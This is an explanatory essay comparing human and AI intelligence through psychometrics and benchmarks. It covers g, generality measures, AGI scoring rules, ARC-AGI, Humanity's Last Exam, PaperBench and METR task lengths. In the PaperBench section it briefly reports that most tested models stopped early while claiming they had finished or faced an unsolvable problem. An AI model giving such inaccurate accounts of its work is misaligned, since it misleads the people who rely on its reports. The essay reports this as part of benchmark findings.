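Whatever causes it, g describes how people differ from one another. If everyone in a town had identical abilities, their test scores would differ only by luck and no general factor would appear, even if every resident were versatile. A high score on g also doesn't show that a particular person is good at everything. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on five tasks with one that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, but we would normally call only the first an all-rounder.

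### Gardner's objection

In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several largely separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, and the ability to understand oneself and other people. On this view, mental tests correlate partly because most of them reward skill with words and logic. A dancer who struggles with algebra would have high bodily intelligence and low logical-mathematical intelligence, and averaging the two would hide both.

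The usual reply is that a general factor, g, leaves room for separate abilities. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that many current tests follow, which puts g at the top of a hierarchy and 17 broad abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and auditory processing, below it. Psychologists added the broad abilities because g alone could not explain all the correlations between test scores. But verbal, mathematical and spatial abilities correlate with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are separate intelligences.

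The reply is weaker for dancing or getting on with people. The same model includes bodily skill and emotional intelligence only tentatively, pending more research. So g works best for tasks psychologists usually test, and an examiner who adds dance and music should expect more reversals in the rankings.

### How often people change places

The ranking of two people of different ages depends heavily on when they take the test. *Fluid* ability, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, starts to decline after young adulthood, as do processing speed and working memory. *Crystallized* ability, which is knowledge such as vocabulary, grows into late adulthood and declines only towards the end of life. A 35-year-old will beat her 5-year-old son at almost any puzzle, but thirty years later he may well beat her at unfamiliar puzzles while she still knows more words.

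Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine found an even wider spread of peaks in 2015, using online tests of nearly 50,000 people and the published norms of standard tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of high school, others levelled off in early adulthood and began to fall in people's thirties, and a few peaked in people's forties or later. There may be no age at which a person is at their best in everything. The exact peak ages are less certain because the study compared people born in different decades, whose schooling also differed.

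People of the same age change rank less often. Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies that tested a total of 87,408 people more than once. For 20-year-olds retested after five years, the average correlation between their two scores was 0.76. The correlation falls as the time between tests grows, but much more slowly after about five years.

Some studies have followed people for most of their lives. Scotland tested nearly all its 11-year-olds in 1932 and in 1947, and researchers retested some of them in old age. *Early Life Origins Cognitive Decline* reports on Finnish men who took a test at about 20 and again at about 68. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula for pairs that change order, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

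| Group | Approximate ages at testing | Correlation | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average from the 205 studies | 20 and 25 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Finnish men | 20 and 68 | 0.87 | 16% |
| Scottish follow-up over 59 years | 11 and 70 | 0.67 | 27% |
| Scottish follow-up over 79 years | 11 and 90 | 0.54 | 32% |

So if we pick two people of the same age at random, the one who scores higher now has between a one in six and a one in three chance of scoring lower on a much later test. Some of these reversals are only noise. If two tests taken a week apart correlate at 0.9, about 14 percent of pairs will change order even though nobody's ability has changed. The people who live to 90 and agree to a retest are also an unusual group, so the figure for that age may be a poor guide to everyone else.

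A reversal becomes much less likely as the original gap grows. Suppose two people take IQ tests five years apart, and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.76. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 on the IQ scale. If the two people score 3 points apart on the first test, the chance that their order reverses on the second is about 43 percent. The chance is about 20 percent for a gap of 15 points and 5 percent for a gap of 30.

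Young children are much harder to rank. Breit and colleagues cite an analysis of twins and adopted children in which the correlation between scores six years apart was just above 0.2 in infancy and above 0.7 by the age of 12. At 0.2, 44 percent of pairs change order, so infants' scores are only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting which of two children will score higher six years later. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the same project, found that rankings by knowledge were more stable than rankings by abilities such as reasoning and speed.

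It is less clear whether people who start ahead also decline more slowly. The review *Is age kinder to the initially more able* describes some studies in which they did and others in which early ability made no difference to the rate of decline. If they do decline more slowly, gaps widen with age and reversals in rank should become rarer. In either case, early ability is the best single predictor of ability in later life, according to the review.

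### Measuring how general one agent is

Since g can't show whether a particular agent is an all-rounder, Hernández-Orallo proposed a separate measure that requires no population. It starts by giving each task a *difficulty*, written h. For each level of difficulty, the examiner records ψ(h), the share of tasks that the agent can do. Plotting these shares gives a curve, from which one can calculate three numbers:

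| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Capability | the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h) dh |
| Spread | √(2m − capability²), where m = ∫h·ψ(h) dh |
| Generality | 1 divided by the spread |

Suppose Steady and Learner take a set of puzzles with difficulties from 0 to 4, with half the puzzles at each level verbal and half numerical. Steady solves every puzzle up to difficulty 2 and none above it. Learner solves every numerical puzzle and no verbal ones, so it solves half the puzzles at every level. A third agent fails every puzzle below difficulty 2 and solves every puzzle above it.

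| | Capability | m | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 2 | 0 | unlimited |
| Learner | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Third agent | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.35 |

All three agents have the same capability, but Steady has the highest possible generality because it never fails a puzzle easier than one it can solve. The measure detects Learner's gap without using information about which puzzles are verbal. An agent that solved everything up to difficulty 3 would be more capable than Steady and just as general, so capability and generality can vary independently.

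A single scale works perfectly when every agent has unlimited generality. A more capable agent can then do everything a less capable one can, and more, so rankings never reverse between fields and capability alone gives the complete ranking. The lower the agents' generality, the less their capability predicts their performance on any particular task.

All of this depends on how the examiner measures difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while the reverse is true of recognising a friend's face. If we rank tasks by how hard people find them, a program that can multiply the numbers but can't recognise the face looks like the third agent in the table. If we rank them by how much computing they take, the same program may look quite general. Researchers gave letter-series puzzles to 48 people and 12 programs, and rated the puzzles' difficulty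 by the computation they required. Two simple programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators of language models to measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. They point out that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles do not always do better when people vote on which answers they prefer. They add that two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. But their basic definition of generality is a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. Someone has to choose that distribution, which raises the same problem as choosing weights for fields.

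### A general factor among AI systems

Programs that do well at one task may not do well at others. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, studied 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition that was meant to encourage all-round players. Each program played five levels of each of 49 games, five times per level. The average correlation between two of these 245 tasks was only 0.106, and about four in ten of the correlations were not positive. A program that beat its rivals at one game was only slightly more likely than not to beat them at another.

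Language models look very different. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Newer studies have found similar patterns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered creative work such as storytelling, and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) included simulated professional tasks. Krakauer used five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

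| Study | Models | Tests or domains | Variation explained by one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are well above the 40 to 60 percent found in people, though the methods differ and using few tests raises the share. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one among 29 models on 27 tasks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Its own analysis supports a single factor, but that factor doesn't explain every pattern in the scores. Among models at the same overall level, those that did better at common-sense sentence completion tended to do worse on a test of whether they repeat popular falsehoods.

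The general factor is so strong partly because the samples mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but the correlation nearly disappears within a single class. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.48 between a model's size and its score on the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size.

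Developers often don't publish the size of their newest models, so researchers adjust for release date instead. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each test, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment in an analysis with three factors, and the largest factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this second drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all. Both studies suggest that a substantial part of the factor reflects general progress, but that models of the same age still differ in overall ability.

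The factor may also be weakening. On four of the tests, Krakauer's first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant factor.

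Among models, a single score is a good summary. Zhu predicted each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors raised this only to 81 percent. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. The formula used for people implies that, at this correlation, about a fifth of pairs of models change order from one benchmark to another, compared with a third of pairs of people.

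### Why the models' scale need not be the human scale

A strong factor among people and a strong factor among models could still be two different scales. For one scale to cover both, a person and a model at the same overall level must have the same expected score on every test. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and they check for it before comparing groups of people. Suppose a model matches people with an IQ of 130 on written puzzles and people with an IQ of 70 when the same puzzles appear as pictures. Its average would be 100, which would poorly predict its performance in either format.

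Haznitrama and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to models from 2025 in written and visual form. The models did better with text. On the pattern puzzles, people did better with pictures, averaging 81 percent on the visual version (in an earlier study) and about 44 percent on the written one. In another test, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. People scored almost perfectly once they had a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. Several models had the full record and still scored close to zero on the hardest visual version. Only 9 to 11 people took the new tests, so the human averages are rough, but the differences are large. Later models may be better with pictures.

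The two factors have different origins as well. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on much of the same internet text, and work to raise scores on known benchmarks. These practices can make models' scores rise together, even on tests that call for different abilities in people. If a stranger is excellent at mathematics, we can often infer that they could also follow a complicated story, because those abilities tend to go together in people. To make the same inference about a model, we need evidence that the abilities also go together in models.

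Factor analysis also misses any weakness that all the models in a sample share. Suppose every model controls the same robot hand and none can tie a shoelace. They would all score zero on a shoelace test. Identical scores can't correlate with scores on other tests, so adding this test to the benchmarks would change neither the factor nor the order of the models. A seven-year-old who scored below every model on the factor could still beat them all at tying shoes.

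## People and AI systems compared field by field

A direct comparison of people and AI systems requires results for both in the same fields. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its fields from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top. It defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of these abilities.

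### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten broad abilities at 10 percent each, so a system that does everything on the list scores 100 percent. They describe the tasks and give sample questions, but set no fixed exam. Anyone can try a model on the tasks and grade it by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
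|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
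| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way out of a drawn maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly; reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that borrowing the list of abilities from psychology prevents a developer from quietly dropping the ones its model fails, because the theory fixed the list in advance. But it also warns that a standardised test for people is only a repeatable procedure and may not measure the same ability in a machine.

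GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so it dominates, and no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do change how far GPT-5 seems to be from a person. Doubling the weight of three abilities to 20 percent each, and dividing the other 40 percent equally among the remaining seven, gives these totals:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27 | 57 |
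| Double weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41 | 74 |
| Double weight for working memory, storage and retrieval | 24 | 44 |

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to any average that lets a strength make up for a missing ability. One alternative is the *geometric mean*, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because a single zero would make the product zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. GPT-5 then gets 16 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 58 percent on the slightly different scores Fourati used. But the 16 percent depends heavily on the replacement value, and using a thousandth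 would have doubled it. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of rules, some lenient and some harsh, and gives GPT-5 24 percent and GPT-4 7 percent.

These rules also measure progress differently. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 percent while its other scores stay the same. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, and the geometric mean would jump to about 55 percent.

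Fourati supports the preferred measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its scores of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. This is weak support. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's competition winner scored 91.25 percent on those puzzles, up from 24.03 percent for last year's winner. The entrants built their systems for the contest, so a high score there is little evidence of ability in hearing or long-term memory.

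These totals are all out of date as of the end of 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the score lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The November 2026 paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still takes its scores for a frontier model from the group's 2025 table.

Anyone grading a newer system would have to decide whether its notes count as memory. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 games and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It can go back to these files when its working memory fills up. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without removing it. On the view in *Extended Intelligence*, the files may be as much a part of the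 agent as Otto's notebook is part of the system that finds the museum. The model might score close to zero for storage without its files but score well with them.

The ten-ability score also can't show where an AI system is ahead of people. Mathematics is worth at most 10 points, whether a model can only solve calculus exercises or can also prove new theorems. A similar ceiling of 60 points in field 1 would cut Learner's day 10 total from 110 to 60. Steady would then dominate, with 60 and 30 against Learner's 60 and 10, and the scores would no longer show the field reversal.

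### Where AI systems lead

Mathematics is the clearest case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems so hard that few people could solve even one.

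The two results belong to different agents. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, so the proof is the joint achievement of a mathematician and a model, while the FrontierMath score is Astra's. AGI Society makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced that proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The best AI systems taken together lead in mathematics, but any one of them may not be able to do everything the others have done.

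AI systems have also overtaken most people at unfamiliar puzzle games within months. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels.

This result puts Astra above the typical player, but not necessarily at the 96th percentile, because it doesn't show how many people are better. A player who needed one action fewer than the median on every level would beat the median on 100 percent of levels and could still lose to four people in ten.

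The best models probably have broader academic knowledge than any individual person. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and AGI Society lists a score of 57.2 percent for Astra with tools. If a specialist's subject had 25 questions and she answered 90 percent of them correctly but no others, she would score less than 1 percent. A well-read specialist would also answer some questions in neighbouring subjects, but hardly enough to reach 50 percent.

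### Where people still lead

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that on the same exam, human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields, while the best model in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 48.4 percent. A team with one human specialist for each subject would therefore beat Astra's 57.2 percent, although people's lead has shrunk since February.

People also did better than AI models in the visual tests that Haznitrama and colleagues ran, but those models were from 2025, and human leads on puzzles have tended not to last.

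A model's low score doesn't by itself show that people lead. AGI Society lists Astra at 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4 percent is below an office worker's score or well above it. AGI Society also reports that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence, so neither side has an established lead in those fields.

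### Hard items solved and easy ones missed

Reversals also occur within a single field. In the ten-ability test, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for musical judgment, which includes saying which of two notes is higher. Most adults would find it easier to compare two notes than to transcribe an hour-long lecture. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning but none for working out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong" after each attempt.

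In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but was doing badly at the two-dimensional puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from move to move, it solved all six levels.

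Memory doesn't explain every failure. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and identified three common kinds of mistake. In one, the model correctly saw an action's immediate effect but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. A player would be making this mistake if they saw that a switch turned on a lamp and concluded that the aim was to light the room, when the lamp only showed the way to the door.

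These items are easy for people but not necessarily for a program, and a person who has watched a program produce a proof will probably trust it too much on such items.

The scoring rule can change whether a person or an AI system ranks higher. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 business questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2 percent under the standard rule and 47.6 percent under a stricter one that counts only complete answers. Suppose a person answers 80 percent of the questions completely and leaves the rest blank. That person would score 80 percent under both rules, trailing GPT-5.4 under the standard rule but leading it by more than 30 points under the strict one. The strict rule makes more sense if someone will act on each answer without checking it. Partial answers still have some value if an experienced colleague will fill in the gaps.

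### Which people to compare with

"Better than people" can mean better than a typical adult, a specialist, the best person alive or a team. GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. According to the essay *Superhuman?*, the first reports put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile, but a later analysis put it in the 69th percentile of test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed. The 69th percentile figure is better for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, and the 48th is closer to what a client choosing a lawyer would want to know.

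The essay gives similar figures for MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Non-specialists score about 35 percent, and experts score about 90 percent in their own fields. A model that scores 86 percent is far above the non-specialists and slightly below the experts.

Hendrycks and colleagues reserve 100 percent for someone who has mastered every ability on their list. A historian who has forgotten calculus would lose 2 points for that alone, and more if she can't keep a beat. GPT-5's 57 percent is therefore its score against an ideal profile, and the average college graduate would also score below 100.

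Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different framework in March 2026, also with ten mental faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with the aim of supplying missing tools for measuring general intelligence. Evaluators would test AI systems on questions kept out of public view, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and locate each system within the range of human results for each faculty. Systems would therefore be compared with real people instead of the ideal profile. This would also set a lower standard, since a representative sample includes many people who left school early or haven't done a puzzle in years. A system could reach the median in all ten faculties and still be worse than a competent professional in every one.

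For practical purposes, the baseline should be whoever would otherwise do the work. A village clinic that can't get a specialist should compare a diagnostic program with its nurse, even if the program would do worse than a professor of medicine. A teaching hospital that has such a professor on staff should compare the program with the professor.

### Fair tools, fair questions and the cost of an answer

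Like OpenAI and ARC Prize, NVIDIA (2026) reports that a harness can greatly change a score. NVIDIA, which was promoting its own agent system, says the system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from a baseline of 30 percent to 100 percent.

Identical conditions don't always make a contest fair. If a harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, the model loses information that nobody can make a human player forget. A system that runs many copies of a model and picks the best answer resembles a team, so perhaps it should face a team of people. In Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2, for example, several agents write candidate solutions separately before another agent revises them.

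The questions can favour either side. If a model has seen a question in training, it may remember the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar new ones, which should make little difference to a model that understands the material. A person who has practised on past exam papers has some of the same advantage, though a model may have seen far more of them.

Humanity's Last Exam is biased in the other direction, against AI models. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). Suppose a person and a program can each answer 800 out of 1,000 questions, and whether one of them knows an answer has no bearing on whether the other does. If the examiner removes the 800 that the program can answer, the program scores zero on the remaining 200 and the person gets about 160 right,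 even though both could answer the same number of the original questions.

The filter was thus partly responsible for the low scores when the exam came out, such as 2.7 percent for GPT-4o. It should affect Astra less, because the organisers used older models. But models learn from much of the same text and tend to share weaknesses, so the experts' lead of more than 30 points may still overstate the difference in knowledge.

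When contestants get nearly every answer right, accuracy no longer distinguishes them. This happened with CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. In June 2026, researchers showed that a corrected version could still distinguish agents by efficiency and reliability. Suppose two agents each get 95 percent of answers right on 100 tasks. One always fails the same five, and the other has a 5 percent chance of failing on any attempt. If they repeat every task ten times, the first will get 95 tasks right every time, and the second only about 60. The first is also easier to work with, because people can learn which five tasks to do themselves.

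The researchers also ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced published results with or without an agent. Those with an agent were about twice as fast. The true gain may be larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts ran out of time. A person and an agent working together may do this job best, and comparing one against the other leaves out that option.

Systems also differ in cost, and a higher cost doesn't always bring a higher score. At the medium setting, Astra scored 38.6 percent for $48,090 with ARC Prize's standard harness. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 98.4 percent for $19,285. The cost was lower because Astra needed fewer actions and therefore fewer calls to the model. Comparing these costs with a human player's would require adding wages and deciding whether to count the years of schooling that someone else paid for.

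### An IQ for a machine

Some people would like to replace all these separate comparisons with one familiar number. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) applies the usual formula to AI models:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (the model's score − the human average) / the human standard deviation

The *standard deviation* measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. If people average 50 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scores 80 gets 145. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. Against specialists who average 75 with the same standard deviation, the model gets 107.5.

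When there is no suitable test with human norms, one can work out a machine's IQ equivalent from the share of people who can match it. IQ scores follow a bell curve by design, so about one person in six scores above 115 and one in 44 above 130. If only one person in 44 can match a machine at a task, the machine's IQ equivalent for that task is 130.

In mathematics contests, it is easy to count how few people reach a given level. The United States sends six students a year to the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of about 4.1 million people born in a typical year. That is about one in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. AI systems achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad in July 2026, which very few contestants do, so their IQ equivalent in contest mathematics would be higher than 170.

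This reasoning assumes that nobody outside the team could have done as well, including students who never heard of the contest or preferred to do something else. It also treats the team size set by the contest rules as a measure of how rare the ability is. If each country could send twelve students, the same team member would count as half as rare, and the score would drop to 168. Doubling the team size lowers the score by only about 2 points this far out on the curve. This stability makes the figure look more trustworthy than it is, since nobody has tested enough people to check that mathematical ability follows a bell curve at a rarity of one in 680,000.

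An IQ summarises many tests, so a rank in one field isn't an IQ. If contest mathematics had a correlation of 0.7 with IQ, people at the 170 level in mathematics would have an average IQ of 149. For a model, we'd need to know how well its contest results predict the rest of its abilities, and we can't infer that from the correlation in people.

IQ equivalents therefore vary widely from field to field, and even within one exam. GPT-4's three percentiles on the bar exam give 119, 107 and 99. On tasks that nearly everyone can do, IQ equivalents can be very low. If 499 out of 500 people can tell which of two notes is higher and a model can't, its IQ equivalent for that task is about 57, regardless of its Olympiad score.

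The method also can't rate an ability that no person has shown. If ability followed the bell curve all the way, the best person among 8 billion would have an IQ of about 195, and there would be nobody above that to count. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 167 years before Alpöge and Claude did, so the method has no rate of human success to convert into an IQ.

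## People and AI systems compared over time

A program may outperform a person when both have an hour to work on a task, but do worse than the same person when both have a day. The ranking can reverse with the time budget even if neither the program nor the person changes. It can also reverse between calendar dates, as when people lead one year and trail the next because a company has released a better program.

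### More hours on the same task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents and people on the same research task, grading their work as the hours passed. Each participant had to write code that reproduced the results of a published machine-learning paper, without looking at the original code. A marking scheme, which participants couldn't see, split the task into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total across 20 papers. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

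Eight machine-learning researchers who had PhDs or were working towards them made three separate attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks. The AI system was o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, which ran for 36 hours.

At first o1 was ahead, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people's scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still working to understand the paper, but were higher than o1's after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human attempts ran longest, the people scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for o1.

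Extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score across all 20 papers only from 24.4 to 26.0 percent. Most of the models tested tended to stop early, claiming they had finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the models to work piece by piece, o1 rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0 to 16.1, which reversed their ranking.

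Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks, showed the same pattern, with AI agents ahead early and people ahead later. Both findings are about 2024 models. The people in PaperBench could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the later lead there was held by researchers with access to AI assistants.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

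The PaperBench curves compare the best of three human attempts with o1's average over three runs. After a week, the researchers kept only the leading person on each paper. This favours the people, because the best of three attempts is usually better than a typical one. The curves also leave out the hours worked by the other two people. If each person had worked ten hours by the end of that week, the result at 48 hours took 68 hours of human work.

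In *best-of-k* scoring, a contestant makes k attempts and only the best one counts. This can raise a program's score a great deal. Suppose a program's one-hour run scores 50 points one time in five and 10 points otherwise, and running it for longer adds nothing. A person scores 30 after eight hours, which beats the program's average of 18 for a single eight-hour run. But if the program spends the eight hours on eight separate runs, it has an 83 percent chance of at least one 50-point run, and its best run averages about 43 points.

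Splitting the time between runs helps only if somebody can tell which run is best. On most RE-Bench tasks, agents can measure their progress with a scoring function. PaperBench contestants have no such function, so a program with eight attempts might submit a bad one. If it chose at random, its expected score would drop back to 18.

Short runs disadvantage an agent that improves as it works. Suppose Steady and Learner each have ten days in field 1, and the examiner resets them before each run and keeps each agent's best run.

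| How the ten days are divided | Steady's best run | Learner's best run |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of two days | 12 | 6 |
| Two runs of five days | 30 | 30 |
| One run of ten days | 60 | 110 |

With two-day runs, Learner never catches up, however many runs it gets. So the time at which a person overtakes a program depends on how the examiner divides the program's hours. In a fair contest, each side could divide its hours in whatever way suits it. People have less choice because they can't forget a failed attempt and start afresh, so an independent second attempt requires a second person.

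### Task lengths since 2024

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a slightly different measure. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the time people needed. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. "Task length" is a better name here, because earlier sections use "horizon" for the time at which an examiner totals the scores.

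If t is the time a person needs and L is the agent's task length, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/L)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With L at 12 hours and b at 1, the agent would succeed on 80 percent of 3-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

Task length measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People never overtake agents on those tasks, so any late human lead must come from the tasks that agents fail.

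With more attempts, a model would solve some of the tasks it failed at first. GPT-5 had a task length of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of solving each task in that last group on each attempt, six attempts would raise its success rate across all three groups from 50 to 66 percent. Any number of further attempts would add less than one percentage point.

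The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in January 2026, at about five hours. That month she guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows from five hours to forty in just under eleven months, which fits the year's results.

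The trend is better established than any single figure. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. It had timed people on only five of those and estimated how long the rest would take.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical, by about as much as one person differs from another, task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a task length of 40 hours, or one working week, could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

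Equal doublings of an AI model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

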